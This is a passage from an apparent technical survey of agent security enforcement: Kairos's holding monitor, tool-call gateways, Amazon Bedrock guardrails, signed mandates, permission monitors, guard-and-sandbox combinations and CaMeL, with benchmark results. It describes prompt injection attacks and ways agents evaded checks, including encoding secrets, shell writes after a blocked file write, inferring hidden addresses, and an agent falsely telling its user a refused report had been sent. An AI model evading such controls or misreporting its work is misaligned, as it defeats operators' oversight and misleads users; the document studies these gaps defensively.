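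*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with a third option, holding the effect while the agent continues. Kairos runs the agent in a microVM and controls the file and network channels from outside. In the paper's example, it puts the new script into a temporary copy of the project that only the agent can see. The agent makes a commit, the script runs, and Kairos blocks the script's attempt to send the key. A decision-maker then reviews the whole sequence and discards the script, which has never reached the real project.

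For each effect, Kairos applies a policy written by the operator:

1. If an explicit rule forbids the effect, refuse it.
2. If the values that steer it come from trusted sources, and the destination may receive the data it carries, release it.
3. Otherwise, hold it.

Steering values include a recipient's address or the command to run. A summary of an e-mail may contain a stranger's words, but the stranger should not determine who receives it. Kairos cannot trace how the model arrived at a value, so it checks whether the value exactly matches one it received from a trusted source, ignoring capitals and spaces.

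Kairos holds each type of effect differently. File changes go into the temporary copy. A request that would change something elsewhere waits at the boundary, and the agent receives a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, as when it fetches a page, Kairos has to decide before sending the request. A person can decide whether to release held effects, but in the tests GPT-4.1 did. The decision-maker can release only what the policy has held and cannot overturn a refusal. If the model's reply is unreadable or the call fails, Kairos refuses the effect.

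Hempel and colleagues tested the decisions on three prompt injection benchmarks. AgentDojo has 629 attack cases in simulated office and banking tasks, AgentDyn has 560 in more open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo has 389 in which another model rewrites each attack over six rounds. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

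| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Kairos | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Kairos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Some rival defences stopped slightly more attacks than Kairos. CaMeL, which turns the user's task into a fixed program before the agent reads anything untrusted, let through only 0.2% of attacks on AgentDojo, but the agent completed just 38.0% of its ordinary tasks. To compare defences on both measures, the team multiplied the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks stopped. Kairos scored 0.851 × (1 − 0.027), or 82.8%, and CaMeL scored 37.9%. Progent, which restricts tool calls using rules that a model derives from the task, came second with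 69.2%.

With holding switched off, Kairos refused everything its policy did not approve. About as many attacks succeeded as before, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. So the policy provided nearly all the protection on AgentDojo, and holding let Kairos use such a strict policy without losing half the work.

These attack figures were all measured outside the microVM. The benchmarks simulate their tools inside a single program, so the team replaced the part that runs the tools with an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for Kairos to evaluate. The adapter supplied the tool's name and arguments, and the policy specified which argument was the destination. At the real boundary, Kairos would receive only file operations and web requests, so its decisions might be worse. The team did measure delays at the real boundary, and found about 1.9 milliseconds per file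 operation and 1.2 milliseconds per web request, which is small compared with the time a model takes to answer. Calls to the decision-maker increased token use by 17.7% on ordinary AgentDojo tasks.

The team ran each configuration once, and AutoDojo's attacker learned only whether an attack had worked, so the 8.8% success rate is a lower bound for more capable attackers. In most of the successful attacks, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and GPT-4.1 treated the document's instructions as the user's own. An agent can also evade the value matching by encoding a secret before sending it to a permitted destination.

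Holding also makes tasks more likely to fail when later steps need the real result of an earlier one. During attacks on AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without any defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and those that continued past two or more succeeded at 62%.

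## How do gateways, tool servers and credentials enforce a rule on every caller?

Kernel rules confine processes one at a time, so after confining the sub-agent, the shop would also have to confine the nightly batch job and every program written later. Alternatively, it could turn the checking service into a gateway by making the refund service refuse connections from anything else. Any new caller, on any machine, would then have to pass the check, even if nobody had remembered to confine it.

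### One refund request through a gateway

A gateway decides whether a request may proceed and then acts on that decision, and engineers often give these two jobs to separate components. The policy decision point compares the request with the rules and returns a decision. The policy enforcement point is on the request's path and can forward, hold or drop the request. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a gateway for tool calls made over MCP and borrows this split from XACML, an older access-control standard.

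Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel, and the sub-agent's model decides to refund 30 euros.

1. The model writes a tool call with an order number and an amount, and the harness sends it to the gateway.
2. The enforcement point holds the call. It reads the caller's identity from the connection and the customer's identity from the login session.
3. The decision point runs the three tests in `check_refund`, along with any limit specific to this caller. It answers permit, deny, or wait for a person.
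4. If the answer is permit, the enforcement point attaches the credential for the refund service, which the sub-agent never receives, and forwards the request.
5. The refund service pays. Its reply returns through the gateway, which can remove card details before the model reads it.

With this split, the shop can change a refund limit once, in the decision point, instead of releasing new versions of ten agents. The enforcement point can also stay small enough to review, as Anderson required. But the split helps only if the enforcement point is outside the caller. If the sub-agent requests a decision from the decision point and then pays the refund itself, the check is cooperative again, because a developer can forget to include the request.

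### Three conditions that make a gateway mandatory

Nothing in these steps forces the sub-agent to contact the gateway. It remains optional until three conditions hold.

One requirement is that no caller has a credential that works without the gateway. In the shop, only the refund service should hold the payment provider's key, and only the gateway should hold the credential for the refund service. A batch job with its own copy of the provider's key can skip both the refund service and the gateway.

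The refund service must also accept calls only from the gateway. Racioppi does this with mutual TLS, in which each end of an encrypted connection proves its identity with a certificate. If the refund service trusted every program on the internal network, the sub-agent's old call, `refund_service.pay(order, amount)`, would still work without a credential.

Finally, the caller's identity must come from outside the arguments that the model writes. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, explain that an agent could otherwise escape the stricter rules written for it. If the tool call had a "caller" field, injected text could cause the sub-agent to write "batch job" there and get the batch job's higher limit. The customer's identity must also come from outside those arguments, because `check_refund` tests whether the order belongs to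 this customer, and that test gives little protection if the model can fill in any customer's name.

| Caller | Credentials | Connection to the refund service | Identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat handler | Remove any refund credential from its settings | Goes through the gateway | Customer comes from the login session |
| Sub-agent | Make sure it does not inherit the chat handler's credentials | The old direct call now fails | Needs an identity that its model cannot write |
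| Retry worker | Remove credentials from the requests it stores | Resends through the gateway, which repeats the check | Keeps the original caller and customer with each request |
| Nightly batch job | Delete its copy of the provider's key and replace the key, in case other copies exist | Fails until someone changes it to use the gateway | Has its own certificate; customer comes from the order record |

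The retry worker could become a confused deputy if the gateway applies the worker's own limit. The sub-agent could then get a large refund paid by letting the first attempt fail and leaving the worker to resend it.

If the sub-agent runs in the same process as the chat handler, both would use the same certificate, and the gateway could not tell them apart unless the harness reliably added the agent's name. Some commercial gateways do not yet support rules for a particular agent. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for models and tools, lets customers write rules for users, teams and accounts, but lists rules for named agents as "coming soon". For now, customers attach guardrails to the model or tool server. These guardrails cover every agent that calls it through the gateway, but they cannot be stricter with one agent than another.

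### Optional and required guardrails on Amazon Bedrock

A check outside the application can still be optional, as in Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service for calling models from several companies. A Bedrock guardrail is a set of filters that AWS stores and runs, so the application's code cannot overwrite it. However, unless the customer adds a rule, the guardrail runs only when a request specifies it.

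AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* includes a sample access policy that lets a program call any model and use a particular guardrail. The policy does not require the guardrail on each model call, so a developer who leaves it out of a request still gets an answer. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes an automated test that flags such policies.

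AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition that customers can add to an access policy so that Bedrock rejects any model request that does not name the required guardrail. If the shop's sub-agent made its model calls under this policy, a call that omitted the guardrail would return an error instead of an unchecked answer.

A customer can also apply a looser rule to a whole organisation. The sample in AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* rejects direct model calls that don't specify a guardrail, but accepts any guardrail, however weak. AWS keeps the rule broad so that individual accounts can add stricter ones. The sample covers two kinds of model call. Another sample in the guide, which blocks direct calls altogether, also lists a third, for submitting prompts in batches, so a team that copies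 the guardrail rule may need a separate one for its batch jobs. AWS also warns that rules that block a list of actions need review whenever it adds a new way to call models.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* documents two exceptions to the per-request requirement. First, a caller can tag the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should check, so harmful text outside the tags goes unchecked, although the guardrail still checks the model's whole response. Second, some AWS services make several model calls internally, not all of them with the guardrail. The calls without it fail if they use a role that requires one, so AWS recommends a separate role. The least-privilege guide has a sample role that can use one named agent but cannot call a model directly. With that role, protection depends on how an administrator configured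 the agent.

In April 2026, AWS made a stronger option generally available, described in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. With this option, Bedrock adds the guardrail to model calls itself, so developers no longer have to name it. An administrator can set one guardrail for an organisation and another for an account. If the request names a third, Bedrock applies all three, and the strictest control takes precedence.

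Several settings still determine which calls the guardrail covers.

| Situation | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The administrator lets callers choose which parts of a prompt to check | Untagged text goes unchecked |
| The administrator excludes a model | Calls to that model run without the enforced guardrail |
| Nobody has set up the guardrail in one of AWS's geographic Regions | Calls in that Region run without it |
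| The policy contains the wrong guardrail identifier | AWS warns that safeguards may not run and that models may become unusable |
| The caller has no permission to use the guardrail | The call fails |
| The model does not support guardrails | The call fails |

Administrators can easily reproduce the tagging problem by copying a sample policy from AWS's documentation. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), preview documentation for AWS's European cloud, tells administrators to set input tags to "ignore" so that callers cannot bypass the check, but the sample policy directly below sets them to "honor". The missing-permission case is safer but could take applications down, and AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* strongly recommends testing every caller's permissions before turning enforcement on.

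Even when configured correctly, these guardrails check only text going to and from a model on Bedrock. The shop's retry worker and batch job don't call a model, and the other two callers don't send the payment itself through Bedrock's model service, so the shop would still need a gateway in front of the refund service. AWS offers a gateway for agents' tool calls and has extended its guardrails to the inputs and outputs of calls that pass through it (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

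### Separate limits for the data owner and the agent

AWS's organisation-wide guardrails let a central team set minimum restrictions that developers can only add to. Millstone and colleagues, several of whom work at the data company Redpanda, apply the same idea to tool calls. In their gateway, the owner of the data or service writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do. A second policy narrows those permissions for a particular agent and can never widen them.

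Let *S* be the set of requests that the owner's policy allows, *A* the set that the agent's policy allows, and *C* the set that the gateway's credential can carry out. In simplified form, a request goes ahead only if it belongs to

*S* ∩ *A* ∩ *C*.

If the owner's policy limits a refund to the purchase price of 80 euros, the limit stays at 80 even when a developer writes a 500-euro limit into the sub-agent's policy. If the developer writes 20 euros instead, the limit drops to 20. However, *A* would no longer restrict the sub-agent if it could claim another identity.

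The gateway can also narrow a database query before sending it, then remove records, fields or secrets from the reply before the model reads them. This requires a connector for each tool, which translates calls and replies into records and fields that the rules can refer to. Connectors may take a lot of work to build because many tools don't declare the structure of their output. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 MCP tools in which only 234 did.

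They tested a simplified version on 71 tasks with simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, widely used systems for tracking work and support requests. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) attempted the tasks with no data-handling rules, with six rules in the prompt, and with the same six rules plus the gateway. The experiment had 3,621 trials, including some further comparisons.

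| Outcome | No rules | Rules in prompt | Rules in prompt and gateway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value appeared in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Agent did the requested job | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did permitted work without a leak or failure | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

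The prompt rules made the answers more discreet but barely reduced how often the model received protected data. A separate test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a second model to review the agent's messages, and 58.6% of trials still failed. The second model reviewed the messages after the tools had run, which was too late to prevent exposure or a forbidden change.

Some tasks were variants of the same scenario. When Millstone and colleagues weighted each scenario equally, the gateway's advantage over prompt rules fell from 57.4 to 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), which is still large.

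With the gateway in place, agents completed fewer jobs, but twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy was supposed to refuse or hold, and no agent completed those. Only five tasks were meant to pass through unchanged, too few to estimate how often the gateway would obstruct ordinary work.

In another comparison, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, 46.7% of trials were free of failures when the only controls were those that refuse calls, narrow queries and filter records. Adding the removal of sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%, then masking other fields and restricting writes brought it to 88.6%, and masking secrets within free text brought it to 100%. So a gateway that can only allow or refuse whole calls and select records would have left failures in more than half of these trials.

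The agents still disclosed some information. In four trials with the gateway, an agent worked out a hidden e-mail address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent repeatedly asked how many records matched a filter on a hidden e-mail field. The gateway withheld the addresses but returned the counts, and the counts revealed parts of the addresses.

The experiment measures *c*, the quality of the check, and assumes that *p*, the share of requests that reach it, is 1. An attacking model pressured the agents over several turns in 20 tasks, but the threat model excludes bypassing the gateway or faking an identity. The results therefore provide little evidence about a batch job with its own key. The test version also could not resume a held call after approval or enforce a limit across several calls. A fault in the simulated systems affected 116 trials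 in the main comparison, but excluding them changed the estimated advantage only slightly, to 40.5 points.

### Signed permissions in Mandato

Racioppi's Mandato focuses more on proving who authorised an action. A mandate is a digitally signed document that names the person or organisation granting authority, the agent receiving it, the tools and arguments the agent may use, and an expiry date. The shop's finance manager could sign one that lets the sub-agent refund up to 20 euros automatically, requires a person to confirm larger refunds of up to 50 euros, and caps the daily total at 500 euros. Mandato denies any call not covered by a valid mandate, and it makes this decision without a language model.

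An agent may pass authority to another only by issuing a mandate narrower than its own. This addresses the problem Li and colleagues found in coding agents, where a sub-agent could write wherever its parent could. For example, a main agent could let a sub-agent read one order without letting it pay refunds.

The decision formula has an apparent weakness, because it permits a call if any matching grant is automatic, even if another forbids it. A broad grant for refunds could therefore override a narrower ban on refunding gift cards. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, any applicable ban stops the call.

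Mandato also records each decision in a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. Each record *r*ᵢ receives a hash, a short value computed from its contents and the previous record's hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ).

The symbol ‖ means the two inputs are joined. Changing an old record changes its hash and every later one. An outside service periodically timestamps the log, so the operator can't rewrite the whole chain without being caught. But Racioppi acknowledges that the operator could still suppress records between timestamps.

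The log covers only calls that pass through the proxy. If the batch job pays a refund with its own key, Mandato records nothing, and an auditor would still find every hash valid. Racioppi argues that agents cannot avoid the proxy because the tool servers accept only the proxy's certificate. But Racioppi also says a team can adopt the proxy easily by redirecting agents to it, without modifying agents or servers. Redirection alone would leave the proxy optional, because anyone could point an agent back at the original server. Someone also has to configure each server to refuse connections that don't come from the proxy.

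Mandato is still under construction, and the paper reports no measurements. The evaluation plan requires that, in 95% of automatic decisions, the proxy add no more than 5% of the median time a tool takes to run. It also requires a log record for every call that the tool servers receive, even when the proxy restarts or the decision service fails. Racioppi accepts that an agent can stay within every limit and still do something unwise. The mandate in the example, for instance, would permit a 20-euro refund for a parcel that arrived on time.

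### Permissions at the tool and the database

The tool or database that carries out a request can also enforce the rule. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several security products at AWS, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend using the company's existing permissions to limit each query to what the user may see, and filtering the results before the model receives them. An agent acting for a person shouldn't be able to open a record which that person can't open in the normal application.

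In the shop, the order-lookup tool could add the logged-in customer's number to every query. This protects that tool, but a second tool written without the filter could return everybody's orders. Many databases can apply the filter themselves, using row-level security. Any tool that connects with the restricted account then receives only the permitted rows, even if its developer forgot the filter. The batch job needs a different account because it has to read all the cancelled orders. If the sub-agent can obtain that account's password, the restriction no longer protects anyone's orders.

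A database can also prevent a double refund when the retry worker and the batch job pay at nearly the same time. The shop could allow only one refund record per order and make the refund service create that record before paying. The second caller would then get an error, even if both had passed `check_refund`.

User permissions are not enough for every action. Customers cannot issue refunds themselves, so the shop's agent would need some authority of its own. In other cases, the user's authority is too broad. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise one engineering project, using a credential that can read many. The database would accept a query about another project, even though that query is unrelated to the task.

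Rittenhouse and Johnson therefore also want a policy engine to evaluate each tool call and deny it unless a rule allows it. They regard this as the most important design pattern for securing agents. They say high-impact actions should go to a person regardless of the system's confidence. If an agent misbehaves, they advise revoking its credentials, blocking its outbound traffic, disabling its tools and restricting its data at the same time. Keeping credentials in a gateway makes them easier to revoke but also makes the gateway a more attractive target.

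### Calls that a gateway does not check

A gateway can receive every request and still leave some responses unchecked. TrueFoundry's gateway skips output guardrails when a model streams its response, because those guardrails need the complete text. Streaming sends an answer piece by piece, so the user can start reading before the model finishes. The caller turns streaming on with an option in the request, so a developer who wants a faster chat window could turn off the output guardrails without realising it.

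TrueFoundry recommends turning streaming off when a model's output will lead to a tool call. A separate guardrail in its gateway checks a tool's arguments before the tool runs, and this would still protect the refund if the tool call went through the gateway. If the application ran the refund function itself, the gateway could not stop the payment after streaming the response.

Customers also choose whether requests are blocked or let through when a guardrail breaks down. TrueFoundry suggests letting them through for much of an agent's traffic and blocking them only for strict requirements such as protecting personal data. Letting requests through keeps agents working during an outage, but a refund guardrail set this way would let requests through unchecked. Another mode only records violations. agentgateway, another gateway product, has a similar "audit" setting that forwards flagged content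 unchanged, although it blocks by default. TrueFoundry advises starting every rule in its recording mode and reviewing a week of results before enforcing it, but the rule provides no protection if the team forgets to turn on enforcement.

Other parts of a protocol may need their own checks. MCP servers can supply documents and prompts as well as tools, but Millstone and colleagues did not test these or streamed responses. They also point out that hiding a tool from the list an agent receives does not stop the agent from calling it, so the gateway has to refuse the call.

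TrueFoundry plans to add checks on messages to and replies from agents that make their model and tool calls outside the gateway. These checks could catch a bad instruction in a message or a leaked secret in a reply. But if the shop's sub-agent kept its own refund credential, it could pay the customer without going through the gateway, which could then check only the reply saying that the money was on its way, not the payment itself.

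## Is a check outside the application always stronger?

Once the shop has moved `check_refund` into a gateway that every caller must pass, it may want to move its other checks too. Traefik's *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells gateways, argues for doing so in general, noting that firewalls do not run inside the applications they protect. An agent reads files that strangers may have written, and it may install packages or run its own code. If any of these compromises the agent's process, every access rule and content filter in that process may fail too. Traefik suggests asking which controls would survive if the agent read a poisoned file.

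However, a control can survive and still do little good if it covers only one of several paths or lacks the information to distinguish a proper refund from an improper one.

### Agent defences against Anderson's criteria

Li and colleagues rated eleven types of defence against Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The table groups types with the same ratings.

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
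| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in the system prompt; marking untrusted text for the model | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions or separate them from data | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks before tool calls; keeping untrusted data away from the planning model; limits on which tools the agent may call; monitors that predict violations | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rules in a dedicated policy language; formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
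| Sandbox around the whole agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Verifiable" here requires that someone can check the policy in advance, so a monitor whose correctness depends on a language model is rated only "partly" verifiable.

The first two rows support Traefik's argument, since injected text can override a rule in the prompt however the rule is worded. Training can make a model less likely to follow injected instructions, which presumably explains the "partly" entry. Elsewhere, though, the paper says that defences in the model's input fail all three criteria.

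The rating for hooks is harder to accept. The same paper found that Gemini CLI's model used the shell to write a file after the file tool had blocked the write. This does not refute the rating, because the model bypassed a path check inside one tool, and a hook can also run before shell commands. But the hook then receives only the text of the command, which may start a program that changes hundreds of files. Anderson's monitor checks every reference to the protected object, while a hook checks every tool call. These are equivalent only when each call has one effect and its arguments describe that effect fully. The shop's refund tool nearly meets both conditions, unlike a shell.

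Li and colleagues say that the criteria apply to a mechanism, not a whole system, and that a check outside the model is non-bypassable only for the path it covers. The ratings are therefore best read as what each design can achieve if somebody connects it to every path. For example, a sandbox earns three ticks, even though Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and is off by default. The ratings also rest on the researchers' analysis of each design, not on attacks against all eleven.

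Anderson's criteria don't require the monitor to have enough information to decide correctly, which the shop also needs. A filter could run every time, resist all tampering and be only ten lines long, yet still let through every improper refund.

### A monitor that reads the agent's own account

A language model can judge requests that no simple rule covers, so some coding agents use a second model to approve or refuse actions. Li and colleagues tested these permission monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI, using a script in place of the agent and gpt-6.1-sol as the monitor.

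Both products failed closed on the broken replies. The team also sent the monitors harmless actions. Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. The Wilson intervals for the false-refusal rate are 0% to 11% for Codex CLI and about 1% to 30% for Claude Code. The team did not try to get a harmful action approved, so the experiment provides no estimate of how many harmful actions the monitors would stop.

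The experiment showed that both monitors receive the text of the proposed action, and that Codex CLI's also receives tool output and the agent's own justification. If a web page contains an injected instruction, the agent may follow it and write a plausible justification, and the monitor may read both the page and the justification before it decides. The attacker's text can therefore reach the monitor even though the monitor runs separately from the agent. Nasr and colleagues fooled most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one, so it would be risky to assume that these monitors are immune.

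Removing the justification from the monitor's input would close one of these routes, but it would also make some decisions harder. If the shop's monitor received only an order number and an amount, it could not judge whether the refund fitted the customer's complaint. An exact rule like `check_refund` ignores the complaint, which makes it hard to manipulate but also means it will approve a refund for a lamp that never broke.

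### Guards and sandboxes have different information

A network filter has even less information, because refund requests go to the same address whether or not the shop owes the refund. If the connection is encrypted, the filter cannot read the amount either. It has to permit both kinds of request or block both.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, studied what happens when a team combines two checks. The first, which they call a guard, inspects the contents of a tool call before the harness runs it. The second, a sandbox, restricts which of the machine's resources the running tool can reach.

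| Action | Information available to the guard | Information available to the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a file | The path in the arguments | The file to which the path really leads |
| Write a file | The path in the arguments | Whether that location is writable |
| Send a web request | The name of the service and the full message | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The files and connections it tries to use |

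Neither kind of check covers everything the other does. The guard inside the application can misjudge a path that leads somewhere unexpected, and the sandbox can't evaluate the purpose of a message.

In the experiments, a coding agent worked on small repository tasks, some of which included sending a status report to an approved service. The attacker could plant text in files the agent would read. The agent was allowed to read a file containing a made-up secret, since real agents often need their configuration, but it was not supposed to send the secret anywhere. A run counted as harmful if the secret reached either of two test servers, if the agent contacted the unapproved one, or if a protected file changed. Singh and Srinivasa checked for these outcomes in the servers' records and the saved files rather than in the controls' own logs.

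The sandbox blocked all network access, including the status reports. One remedy was a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that delivered any request the guard had approved. The guard checked only where a request was going. In the last configuration, the mediator also refused any message containing a complete line from the secret file. Singh and Srinivasa completed a pilot of 110 runs and then a larger set of 300.

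| Controls | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Ordinary tasks completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Ordinary tasks completed, larger set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
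| The same, with the line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone was the safest option and the least useful. In the larger set, every ordinary task that needed the network failed and every local one succeeded. Adding the mediator made all the uploads work again, but it also allowed leaks. The guard alone and the full combination each leaked the secret twice in the pilot and four times in the larger set. Adding the sandbox prevented changes to protected files, but it did not stop leaks through the mediator, because those requests never went through the sandbox.

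The guard had the whole message and could have prevented these leaks, but nobody had written a rule about the contents. The line check was such a rule. It worked in the pilot, but in the larger set it missed two cases where the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line. Both cases came from the same task, so they show that the gap exists but give little evidence of how common it is.

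In a further 72 runs, the agent sometimes sent the secret in encoded form, and both the line check and the program that counted leaks missed it. Later decoding revealed three leaks that the program had recorded as harmless, two of them in runs with only the guard. The same runs included paths that led to a protected file under another name. These paths got past the guard's path rule, and the file changed unless the sandbox's read-only setting was active.

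Singh and Srinivasa then repeated the comparison with two existing products. The guard was SafeAgents, which combines a scanner with a language model that acts as a judge, and the sandbox was NVIDIA's OpenShell. They tested each configuration in twelve attack runs and four ordinary ones.

| Controls | Harmful | Not harmful | Unscored | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither restriction | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
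| SafeAgents | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenShell | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Both | 0 | 9 | 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, with mediator | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 of 4 |

The judge gave no readable verdict in the twelve unscored runs. SafeAgents blocked the action each time, but Singh and Srinivasa did not count this as a successful judgement. A later replay showed that the judge had used its whole output allowance on reasoning before it finished an answer. With a larger allowance, it produced readable refusals. If all the unscored runs had been harmful, SafeAgents alone would have had eight harmful runs and the combination with the mediator seven, so the table does not show which of the two was safer. In the two leaks through the mediator, the scanner found nothing suspicious and never called the judge, so the judge's fault did not cause them.

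In the last experiment, the mediator accepted only a few exact status messages. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both honest reports because the agent had written its line breaks in a different notation. After every refusal, the agent told its user that the report had been sent. A revised rule that allowed this notation accepted both honest reports and still blocked both attacks. This worked because the format of the permitted message was known in advance. A refund request also has a fixed format, so it is much easier to check than an e-mail or a free-form report.

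These are small studies with one model and hand-written attacks that did not adapt to the defences. Zero harmful runs out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, and zero out of 36 with up to 8%. Allowing for the repeated tasks would raise these limits. In the two main sets, some refusals attributed to the "sandbox" came from checks in the harness, so the results do not cleanly separate inner from outer enforcement. The researchers also used their own mediator, and a commercial one might check contents by default.

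### Checks close to the application can be mandatory

Placing a check outside the application is one way to stop callers from skipping it. Around 2000, the computer scientists Úlfar Erlingsson and Fred Schneider developed another, the inlined reference monitor. Before a program runs, a trusted tool rewrites its compiled code to insert a check before every operation the policy covers. The check runs inside the program but is still mandatory, because the program's author does not decide where the checks go, and the rewriting must ensure that the program can neither jump past a check nor overwrite the data it uses. Java's type and memory rules already prevent much of this, while ordinary machine code needs extra instructions that restrict where the program can write and jump.

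The shop could, in principle, pass the sub-agent's code through such a tool, which would insert `check_refund` before every payment, including the one where the developer forgot it. Unlike a kernel filter, the inserted check could also read the program's own data, such as the current order. The method works only when something prevents the program from undoing the rewriting. Python would be a poor language for this, because other code in the process could replace the inserted check.

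Son's Governed MCP uses WebAssembly to separate the agent from its gateway. A program compiled to WebAssembly can use only its own block of memory and call only the functions that its host supplies. Son's system supplies 18. Calls to 15 of them pass through the gateway, and the other three only return information. If an agent's code requires any other function, the system does not load it. The agent therefore cannot replace the gateway's check in memory, as it could if the check were a Python library, even though the agent and the gateway run on the same computer.

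This also makes the six uncovered paths in Son's test look less serious. All six belong to a separate interface for ordinary programs, and the 18 functions and 20 registered tools had no gaps. But the separation depends on the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code, and Son notes that the compiler he uses has had bugs that could break that separation. A team that chooses this boundary has to trust the compiler instead of the hardware that separates processes.

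The gateway's coverage is more impressive than its accuracy. In Son's tests, the full gateway let through 7 of the 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language-model layer, it let through 27 dangerous calls, which explains the fall in its F1 score. One dangerous call that got through hid every file in a website's folder. The command looked like routine renaming, and the model wasn't given any information about what the folder was for. The gateway can judge only about 2.8 calls per second because all agents share one copy of the model. Son wrote and labelled the test calls himself, so the error rates might be quite different on other people's calls.

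CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, makes its check mandatory by controlling how the model acts. An ordinary agent reads a tool's result and then decides what to do next. In CaMeL, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, the decisions come first:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program says which tools to call and in what order.
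2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls itself. The model has no other route to the tools.
3. The interpreter stores each result in a variable, which the privileged model does not read. If the task requires something from untrusted text, such as a name in an e-mail, a second model extracts it. This quarantined model has no tools.
4. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter applies policies that can refuse the call on the basis of these records.

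An injected instruction in an e-mail can change the value of a variable, but it cannot add a step to the program. If it changes the recipient of a message, a policy can still block the message because the address came from an untrusted source.

CaMeL's interpreter is ordinary software inside the application. The model can't skip the interpreter's check, because it can only write programs for the interpreter to run, but the shop's nightly batch job never uses the interpreter and so avoids the check. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, and the shop's users are its customers, so a customer who asks for an undeserved refund would be giving CaMeL a legitimate task. The shop would have to treat the customer's message as untrusted data and write the plan itself, or rely on `check_refund` as before.

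Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion differ widely. Its designers, cited by Singh and Srinivasa, reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. When Hempel and colleagues compared it with Kairos, CaMeL completed 38.0%, against 82.7% without a defence. The choice of model may explain part of the gap, since CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before reading any of the data. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or change the prompt.

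CaMeL's protection can also break down when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave each of three agents its own CaMeL interpreter. A main agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and pass a summary to a notification agent. The database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outsider. The first two agents handled this text as untrusted data, so it did not affect their plans. But the main agent put the summary into its message telling the notification agent what to do. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its privileged model added a step that e-mailed the data to the outsider.

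All three interpreters worked as designed, but untrusted text was treated as trusted when one agent passed it to the next. A policy on the recipient's address would probably not have helped, since the notification agent received the address in a trusted request. Under a mild assumption about what the agents can do, Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem affects any hierarchy of two or more such agents if even one tool returns untrusted text. They fix it by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data.

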